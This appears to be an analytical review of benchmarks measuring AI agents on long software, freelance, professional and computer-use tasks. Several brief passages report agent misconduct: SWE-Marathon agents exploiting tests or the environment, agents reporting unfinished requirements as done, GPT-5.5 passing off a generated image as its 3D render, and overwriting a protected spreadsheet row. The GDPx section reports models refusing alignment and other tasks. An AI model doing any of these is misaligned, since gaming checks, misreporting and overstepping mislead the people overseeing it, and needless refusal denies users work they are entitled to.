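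The trend also describes work with clear goals and results that are easy to check. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR's new open-ended tasks, which showed models' weakness in judgment, are meant to cover some of this. A similar caveat applies to the speed-up in AI progress generally. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

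### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its researchers actually gave to agents, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI classifier looks for evidence of each task's outcome and excludes uncertain cases. Tasks are grouped by how long a person would probably have needed. Success generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

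A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success rates fell less with task length than a constant risk of failure per hour would predict. At a constant risk, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 21% on six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46), but the actual rate on tasks of about six hours was 35%.

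The type of work seems to have mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length groups. Length could still explain some of this gap if, for example, most monitoring jobs are short.

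No single explanation fits the ranking neatly. Serving code was the hardest of the three jobs, but it should have been one of the easier ones if a lack of learning signal were the main problem, because a program can check whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. One possible reason is that this code has to work with OpenAI's own hardware and internal systems, which have little public text to learn from. Launching a training run also depends on internal systems, whereas monitoring one mostly requires reading its output and noticing when something has gone wrong. Missing data or missing context may therefore be at least part of the cause, although the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

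An agent can fail most jobs of a certain type and still be very useful to someone supervising it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

### Naam's critique

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against METR's chart on these data and similar figures from Google. He finds that, at 80% success, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own numbers would imply because he allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

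For comparison, Naam estimates what METR's 80% horizon would be for these models from their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. As a rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

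Part of the gap arises because the measures are based on different people's times. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's are for its own researchers, who are experts in the relevant field. Naam accepts that such an expert might be up to ten times faster. If they are ten times faster, the remaining gaps are 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, which would close in about six or seven months on METR's trend. If they are only three times faster, the gaps are still more than tenfold.

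Naam's claim about growth also depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. The rough estimates below come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the length groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
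| Steepness (*b*) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but at 80% it barely moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since it doesn't include his adjustments. Still, the calculation shows how both sides could be right about the same agents, which got much better at long tasks but kept failing a fair number of short ones.

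The fall in *b* means that task length had become a weaker predictor of whether an agent would succeed. If length were the main limit on agents, their failures on 15-minute tasks should have disappeared first. Those failures remained, which suggests that some short tasks were hard for another reason, such as an unclear request or a fact about the company that nobody had told the agent.

The mix of tasks may have changed too. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level work over time. If tasks of a given length also became harder, success rates would rise more slowly than the agents improved. But researchers probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, which would make the success rates look too high. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would avoid both problems.

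None of these replies supports the strongest reading of METR's chart, that a company can give a week's work to a model with a horizon of one working week and leave it unchecked until the end. Naam is right that this requires a high success rate on real tasks, and the evidence for fast progress on such tasks at an 80% success rate is weak.

### SWE-Marathon: weeks of work in one attempt

In *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026), Desai, Hu and colleagues gave agents 20 longer software projects and estimated that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many machines, in the programming language Rust. Others were to build a C compiler, a spreadsheet program like Excel, and a working copy of the messaging service Slack.

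Each project had a human-written solution, which showed that it could be completed. Most also had visible tests that the agent could run without limit, but the final score depended on stricter hidden tests. The Kubernetes project had about 3,600 hidden tests. For some of the product copies, a second agent used the finished program through its on-screen interface to check that it worked for a user, and the project counted only if it passed both the tests and this check.

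The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each project. No combination completed more than 30% of its attempts. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, and one used 877 million. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best score may be much higher now.

A score below 30% is about what one would expect from METR's curve. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a curve of average steepness should complete 31% of 40-hour tasks and 6% of 400-hour ones. The overall result is therefore consistent with task length being the main obstacle.

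The way agents failed makes limited context a less convincing explanation. Desai and colleagues found that agents often checked their own work badly, declared a project impossible, or stopped too early. An agent that runs out of context might do any of these, but so might one that has plenty of context left and misjudges the state of its work. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the tests or the environment rather than do the job as intended. Before accepting each project, the researchers had used another agent to look for such loopholes and had fixed the ones they confirmed.

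Agents had two to ten hours per project, depending on difficulty. That is generous given how quickly they write code, but some tests and training runs take as long for an agent as for a person. More time might have helped on projects with these slow steps, though not if the agent had already given up.

### SWE-CoWork: finding out what to build

In all 20 SWE-Marathon projects, the agent received written instructions at the start, but a programmer at a company often has to ask colleagues what they want. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark by Xinping Lei and other researchers that simulates this. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different code repository. In each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold pieces of the requirements, some of which conflict.

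The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change does what it should, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. It seems to have stopped asking too soon. Agents also left out requirements they had been told about, and some requirements they reported as finished failed their tests.

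In the most informative experiment, Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start. Their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but Faisal reports that full completion did not improve. If this is right, the models' failure to collect requirements cannot explain why completion was so low.

This result is surprising because, if failures were spread evenly and independently, a rise from 63% to 79% on individual tests would raise full completion from 8% to about 28%. That increase, some 20 more of the 101 assignments, would be too large to miss. The extra passes must instead have been in assignments that still failed for some other reason. For example, an agent that met every requirement except one much harder than the rest would still fail the assignment.

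This counts against the simplest version of the short-context explanation, that an agent would do the job if it had the information. The agent may still have the information in its window but use it poorly. The researchers could test this by reminding the agent of each requirement just before it starts work on that requirement. If the completion rate still didn't rise, the difficulty would more likely lie in writing or checking the code. It would also help to know how often human programmers complete the same assignments, since conflicting requirements would cause some of them to fail too.

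Other recent tests show a similar gap between partial and full success when agents get their instructions directly. When the payments company Stripe tested agents on connecting software to its payment system, their average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of attempts passed every required check, according to Faisal. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, edit and improve other agents, and concluded that none came close to meeting the requirements. Some of the resulting agents handled the examples the builder could see but not new ones. Others had code that looked complete but did very little when it ran.

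### The port of Bun to Rust

The strongest evidence that models can manage long projects is a port (a rewrite in another programming language) of Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026, AI agents reportedly ported Bun's code, which was mostly in Zig, to Rust in 11 days. A job of this size would normally take a team of programmers many months. However, the 11 days are elapsed time, which is little indication of how much people steered the agents.

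It was not a complete surprise, because *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had already listed three projects that agents had done, though not perfectly, and that would take a person weeks or months: a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a very large game. All three were "very well-specified", in the essay's words.

A port is about as well specified as a software project can be. The old program defines what the new one should do, so an agent doesn't have to interview colleagues or reconcile conflicting wishes. It can check its work by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results. Bun also had a large collection of tests, so the agents could find out within minutes whether a piece worked and fix mistakes before building on them.

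Good tests can make up for a lot of unreliability. Suppose a project has many separate parts, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Whenever a test catches a mistake, the agent retries that part. The next table shows the agent's chance of finishing with every part correct.

| Share of mistakes that the tests catch | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | almost zero |
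| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 59% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. When the tests miss a tenth as many mistakes, it can take on a project ten times as long with the same chance of success. This idealised example assumes that parts don't affect one another and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But it suggests why an agent might finish a port that takes months of human work and fail at a much smaller assignment with no written definition of "correct".

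However, tests alone are not enough. SWE-Marathon includes several ports, and the best agents still completed fewer than 30% of their attempts across the whole suite. Those agents were older models, had hours rather than days, couldn't see the final tests, and had no person to help when they got stuck. Any of these differences might explain why the Bun port succeeded.

Researchers could use SWE-Marathon's ports to test whether time or the quality of feedback matters more. They could run the same current model with a ten-hour limit and an eleven-day limit, giving it either a small or a thorough set of visible tests in each case, and score every run on a separate hidden set. If extra time made most of the difference, the agents had been limited more by time than by ability. If thorough tests made most of the difference, the quality of feedback during a software project would predict whether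 agents can finish it better than the project's length would.

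## Commissioned professional projects in design, finance, law and other fields

Outside software, few professionals can run a set of tests to check whether a job is done. A freelance designer sends the client a floor plan or an animation, and the client decides whether to accept it. Such work is therefore a good way to judge whether the lack of a learning signal or the length of the task is the bigger obstacle for AI models.

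### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which a client had already paid for. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site. Some projects came from elsewhere online, with the creators' permission.

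Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, computer-aided design, architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Together they took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took 450 hours.

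An agent receives the brief and the files. Three judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges allow the agent similar ones. They don't use a checklist, because the researchers found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable, because almost everything failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted. They also re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no wrongful rejections, but a sample that small can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score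 at the time.

The human work in the comparison is also better than a typical freelancer's. Freelancers probably sold samples they were proud of, and the researchers dropped projects in which the human work wouldn't have satisfied a client. Each project has only one professional's version, so the index doesn't measure how often a second freelancer would match the first. A fair target for a model is therefore probably somewhat below 100%.

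The test left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and this made it harder for models in another way. But it also left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which might have been harder still.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% included corrupt or unusable files. One common fault was a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

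The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model or agent | Projects matched, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
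| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

An earlier figure of 16.1% (35 of 218 projects) is consistent with 15.8% (38 of 240). With so few successes, the range of uncertainty from chance alone is roughly 12% to 21%. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so today's best rate may well be higher.

Testing conditions improved along with the models. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and one of the harnesses had a default limit of one hour. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each deliverable and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how an older model performs under these conditions, so how much they contributed to the rise from 2.5% is unknown. Opus 4.8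 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness, so comparing them gives a better measure of the models' own improvement. The rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

An automation rate doesn't measure how much money an agent would save. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals' work. Most runs stopped before the limit, so the real figure is lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 good deliverables among the 240.

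### What was wrong with the ring

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (an oval with two pointed ends) instead of the rectangular one. The agent received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because of its "low-effort rounded prong design". Prongs are the small metal claws that hold the stone. The points of a marquise stone chip easily, so jewellers usually protect them with V-shaped prongs. A client might overlook the rounded prongs in a picture, but they would matter to the jeweller making the ring.

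Missing training data is a more plausible cause of this failure than a short context window, since the whole job came with one photograph and one table. The web has many more pictures of finished rings than 3D files showing how to build them. A missing learning signal is also plausible, because a program can easily check that a 3D file opens, but not whether a jeweller would accept the prongs.

GPT-5.5 failed in a more worrying way on another project, which asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who saw only that might have paid for the work without realizing that the picture didn't show the model.

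### Longer projects were no harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by the hours they had taken a professional and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This is the most important finding for judging the rival explanations of why models fall short.

This is very different from what METR found in software. If success fell with project length at the average steepness METR found, a model that succeeds on 15.8% of 11.5-hour projects would succeed on about 58% of projects a tenth as long and 2.5% of projects ten times as long. A difference that large would be hard to miss, even with a few dozen successes.

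Across varied professional work, whether current models can do a job seems to depend much more on the kind of job than on its length. They fail at transcribing a piece of music and playtesting a real-time game, which may take a professional little time. But they can finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

A real effect of length could still be hidden in these results, most obviously by the mix of projects. Hypothetically, this could happen if models were better at illustration than at engineering drawings, and illustration made up a quarter of the short projects but three quarters of the long ones.

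| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success at illustration | 30% | 20% |
| Success at engineering drawings | 10% | 5% |
| Success overall | 15% | 16% |

Longer projects are harder in both fields, yet the overall success rate rises slightly with project length. Comparing projects within each category would reveal this, but 240 projects in 23 categories is only about ten per category, and Fable 5 would have one or two successes in each.

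The human times are also rough. Freelancers reported them from memory or records, often as round numbers, and 16% of projects have no reported time. A slow beginner may have spent 20 hours on a simple job. Errors like these make any relationship look flatter than it is. They probably don't explain the whole result, because the reported times correlate closely with project cost (0.785 on a logarithmic scale).

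Human hours may also be the wrong measure of a project's length for an agent. An illustrator may spend a day shading a picture that an image generator produces in one step. The short-context explanation is about how much an agent has to read, remember and do, so it could be right even if human hours do not predict how well agents perform. The researchers had also removed projects that depended on talking to the client, and long projects are often hard because the client keeps changing the brief.

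The flat relationship is therefore strong evidence against the idea that models fail at long jobs whatever the field, but much weaker evidence on whether length matters within a single field. A better experiment would ask for the same kind of work at different lengths, such as one ring and a matching collection of ten, or a one-minute and a ten-minute animation for the same company. If agents succeeded at the short versions and failed at the long ones, that would show that length matters within a field.

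### Agents' Last Exam

The Remote Labor Index excludes most legal work because the files contained personal information, and none of its 23 categories is accounting or financial planning. *Agents' Last Exam*, released in June 2026 by researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers law and finance, along with medicine, engineering, science and the media.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, developed with more than 250 experts. Many tasks are based on projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. Programs do almost all the grading, usually by comparing the agent's output with a hidden reference. This makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it limits which tasks can be included. For example, the researchers would reject a task to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because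 a program can compare the copy with the original.

In June, the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. On the easiest of three levels, it had a partial-credit score of 64.7% but completed only 38.1% of tasks. No combination completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Agents had five hours per task, but only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, so more time would probably not have helped much.

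Models can fail at short, repetitive work. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose the better of two readers' outlines of a collapsed area of lung on each of nine chest X-rays. It examined a few images in detail, then decided the rest from the coordinates and rules of thumb. It submitted all three required files but earned only a third of the credit.

In Sun and colleagues' breakdown of failures by Opus 4.7, only 25% were gaps in specialist knowledge. Another 30% were wrong strategies that the classification explicitly does not attribute to ignorance of the field, and in 17% the agent gave up early or left out something it had to deliver. These figures only weakly support the paper's claim that most failures come from a lack of specialist knowledge, a claim that would favour the explanation from missing data. The breakdown is also uncertain, because one AI model summarised each failure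 and an older one, GPT-4o, classified the summaries.

The test also suggests that scores from human judges and scores from programs reflect different qualities. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5 here, 24% to 22%, but Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. This may be because Fable 5's work is more polished, which would affect a client's judgment much more than a program's score.

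Scores have risen quickly since June. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 45.9% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Part of the rise may come from the new version of the test, which has 122 public tasks. On an earlier Snorkel AI leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and Astra 34.2%. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped fund the test.

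Sun and colleagues don't report a success rate for people. In many cases an expert completed the original project, but a second expert might not pass the automatic grader. In a task on injection moulding, for example, each number must be within 1% of a reference value. Until other practitioners attempt the same tasks, a score of 45.9% can't show how far models are behind them.

### GDPx, and the zeros in finance and law

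The lowest recent scores come from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It covers 11 fields that the firm expects to earn AI companies the most money, including chip design, biology, quantitative trading, finance and law. The best model scored 12% under an eight-hour limit, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Opus 5.5 was the best model overall, while Astra led in materials science and in tasks related to AI improving itself.

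Models that score zero here may still be useful to a lawyer or an accountant. Kan and colleagues write about the expertise needed to make tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time. If a test selects tasks because models fail them, the selection partly explains a low score. Fourteen specialist data companies also helped to build GDPx, and companies that sell training data have an interest in showing what models can't yet do.

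Other tests in the same fields give much higher scores. In the June results from *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 earned about 50–55% in partial credit on business and legal tasks. The best scores on Snorkel AI's own tests are 46.0% for legal work and 25.1% for finance. On a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Astra has the top score, 15.8%. The range from zero to 46% reflects the choice of tasks and how they are graded at least as much as the difficulty of law or finance.

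Safety filters also lower the overall GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, which sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three fields. They think Gemini 4 Carbon probably did best in biology because its filters are weaker. A refusal matters to a customer who needs the work done, but it doesn't measure the model's skill.

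The filters don't explain the zeros in finance and law, which are outside those three fields. The obvious next step is to give practising lawyers and financial analysts the same tasks, files and eight hours. If they completed most of the tasks, the zeros on GDPx would show a very large gap between models and professionals. If they mostly failed too, the zeros would be no more evidence of a gap than the low scores on the unsolved Erdős problems.

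## Operating desktop and web software

Many programs that professionals use have no command line, so an agent has to operate them through the screen, as a person does. On short tasks of this kind, the best agents of 2026 outperform the people tested in the best-known comparison. On a newer test, where a typical task takes a person about an hour and a half, the top-scoring agent listed in late November 2026 fully completed only 41.7% of them.

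### How an agent uses a screen

A computer-use agent starts with an instruction and a screenshot. The model chooses an action, such as typing a word or clicking at specific screen coordinates. The harness carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done or reaches a limit on time or steps. In OSWorld, the best-known test of this work, the agent may also get an accessibility tree, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The tree is a structured description of the screen, including its buttons and menus, so the model doesn't have to find them all in the screenshot.

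A click fails if the model gets the coordinates slightly wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where in a task agents go wrong. The important failures included bad clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

A model can also miss a change on the screen. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, but the next screenshot came too early to show it. The agent had to ask for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

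Agents have even more trouble with interface elements that move. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a hotel booking page with a pop-up advertisement that kept moving. The close button was visible in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Astra took about 13 seconds for each batch of actions even at low reasoning effort, which is far too slow for real-time games and other programs that don't wait for input.

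On longer tasks, agents lose track of information spread over several windows. One task from Yuan and colleagues is to file an expense claim using emails, bank records, a policy document and an earlier report. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but submitted the claim with some incorrect daily allowances and attachments. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the rules while the agent was working, and it missed an approval.

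### The human score on OSWorld

OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 computer tasks, and a script checks each one by inspecting the computer's final state. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best agent at the time completed about 12%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 72.7% according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld*, or about one task more than people did. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reports 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. By September, several developers had reported scores between 78.7% and 86.1%.

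Digitalic describes GPT-5.4 as more reliable than an expert operator, but the people in the comparison were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before and typically took about two minutes per task. Someone who works in spreadsheets all day would probably fail far fewer than 28% of two-minute spreadsheet tasks.

The human score also comes from the original test, whereas the recent model scores come from OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 version that fixed more than 300 problems with the instructions and scoring. Some of the 28% of tasks that people failed may have been faulty. A high score also partly reflects programming ability. An Epoch AI analysis cited by Digitalic found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks from a terminal without touching the graphical interface, and could use Python scripts as shortcuts in another 30%.

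Even so, models may have little room to improve on tasks this short. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 56 combinations of model and settings on a representative set of 50 tasks. The best score was 91.6%, which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reached. Because none of the three companies' models scored higher, the remaining tasks may well be faulty.

### OSWorld 2.0

Yuan and colleagues' new test has 108 much longer jobs, which take a skilled user a median of about 1.6 hours. Three quarters involve at least two applications or services. Messages can arrive partway through, and in some jobs the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Jobs have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent must pass all of them to fully complete a job.

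Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of jobs and averaging a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% and 49.5%. Most unfinished jobs were far from done, although Yuan and colleagues call the strict threshold a hard "last mile". Counting completed jobs as 100%, Opus 4.8 averaged only 43% on the rest.

The main results include how long people took but not how often they succeeded. Two annotators completed each job to check that it was possible, but this does not show how often a practised operator would meet all 27 checkpoints at the first attempt. The jobs may also be easier than real expert work, because about 90% of them came from a small team of annotators who learned the fields from tutorials, documentation and trying out the software.

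Agents do worse on longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Yet of the jobs that a person should finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents (five models averaged less than 30% in partial credit) and only 11% were easy. The moving pop-up shows why short jobs can be hard. A person can close it in a moment, but even an agent with unlimited memory would click in the wrong place.

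### Why Astra's 72.6% is a different kind of score

OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8's 20.6% from three months earlier is not a partial score, so the two can't be compared directly. The nearest equivalent for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, but that comes from an earlier release of the test. OpenAI also used only the jobs that run offline and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort.

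Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed these scores in late November 2026:

| Model or agent | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | None listed | OpenAI, its developer |
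| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, its developer |

Opus 5 and Sai have partial scores within five points of Astra's, and each fully completed about 30% of the jobs, so Astra probably fully completed a similar share. The two measures are only loosely related, since Sai scored higher than Opus 5 on partial credit but fully completed fewer jobs.

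Fable 5.1's 41.7% is the highest full-completion score on the list, but Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading. These changes may have raised scores considerably. Opus 5 appears to have scored 39.6% in Anthropic's results, as reproduced by Tabbit, about eight points more than in Snorkel AI's run. Without Anthropic's modified run, the highest score is 32.0%. Steel.dev had no result for Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current model may do better.

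OS-Omni, a newer test published on 27 November 2026, covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still trail people significantly on long tasks.

### Speed and wasted steps

Early agents were slow as well as unreliable. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out the most efficient sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks and compared 16 agents with it. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, and most of the delay came from the model planning and reviewing its own work. Later that year, *UI-CUBE* (2025) found that agents needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, which took people 5.6 steps.

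On short tasks, the best agents have since become faster than the students. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Astra averaged 90 seconds per task at low reasoning effort, compared with 112 seconds for people on the original set. Much of this speed comes from sending several actions at once. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra at its highest effort but limited it to one action per response, its score stayed the same and its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

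Astra doesn't always use the efficient method, though. One task was to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. In one run Astra entered the formulas for successive rows separately and took 97 seconds. In another it selected the whole column and filled it with a single formula, as an experienced spreadsheet user always would, and took 40 seconds.

Faster screenshots don't help if the agent can't time its actions. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time Astra spent waiting for the computer from about 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, but the average task took ten seconds longer. The screenshots often arrived before the program had responded, so Astra had to take another. Thinking less can also make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

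On long jobs, agents are much faster than people but leave more undone. Astra needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 job in OpenAI's simulations, less than half the median time for a person. Whether this speed saves time overall depends on how long someone needs to find and complete the unfinished work.

### Many tasks at once

Office workers rarely finish a task without interruption. In the Microsoft paper *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and Biringa (2026) tested agents that had to switch between dozens of tasks in sessions lasting hours. As the load rose from 25% to 100%, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. The pattern was similar in three separate implementations.

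This could mean that information from one task interferes with another, as Jaye and colleagues interpret it. They propose giving each task its own subagent and storing what the agent learns in several layers of memory. But a person given four times as much work in the same hours would also finish a smaller share of it. If "load" means the number of tasks, the fully loaded agents still finished about twice as many tasks in total. A test for interference would have to give agents the same time and number of steps per task at every load.

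### Memory, vision, feedback or know-how

Screenshots take up a lot of the context window. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per OSWorld 2.0 job when it took one action at a time. If each step adds a screenshot of 1,500 tokens, the images total 477,000 tokens, so a harness may have to discard the older ones. Yuan and colleagues found that agents often kept early findings only in a compressed form and had lost the details by the end.

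In the same paper, when Opus 4.7 could send several actions at once, it needed only 161 steps and so about half as many screenshots. Full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but the partial score did not improve. The rise is only four or five jobs out of 108, and the agent also performed nearly twice as many actions within the same 500-step limit. If the number of screenshots were the main problem, halving it should probably have helped more.

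The evidence on vision is mixed. METR's much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight and the bad clicks Dong reports both suggest that poor perception is a large part of the problem. In OSWorld 2.0, however, agents scored lowest on tasks that depend on information that is missing from the instructions or changes partway through. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit on tasks that need visual precision (51.2%) than on the whole test (49.5%), but this is weak evidence about its vision because it spent 78% of its effort on code, files and other methods that bypass the screen. Opus 4.7, which used the screen more, scored lower on these tasks (43.9%) than on the whole test (about 49%).

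These shortcuts can also cause errors. In the purchasing job, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows.

A lack of automatic feedback explains less here than in design or law, since scripts can check most of these tasks. The difficulty is finding tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks in every run, six in none, and two in only some. Training that compares several attempts at the same task would gain almost nothing from the 48 with consistent results. OSWorld 2.0's longest jobs are too hard for agents to complete, although its checkpoints could provide a training signal for partial progress.

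Missing data seems to matter more. Yuan and colleagues note that companies rarely publish complete workflows because they contain private data and depend on in-house tools, so most public material consists of beginners' tutorials or fixes for isolated problems. Tutorials also rarely show someone noticing and undoing a mistake. In OSWorld 2.0, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors, which fits the compounding errors one would expect from a model trained mostly on examples of work that went smoothly.

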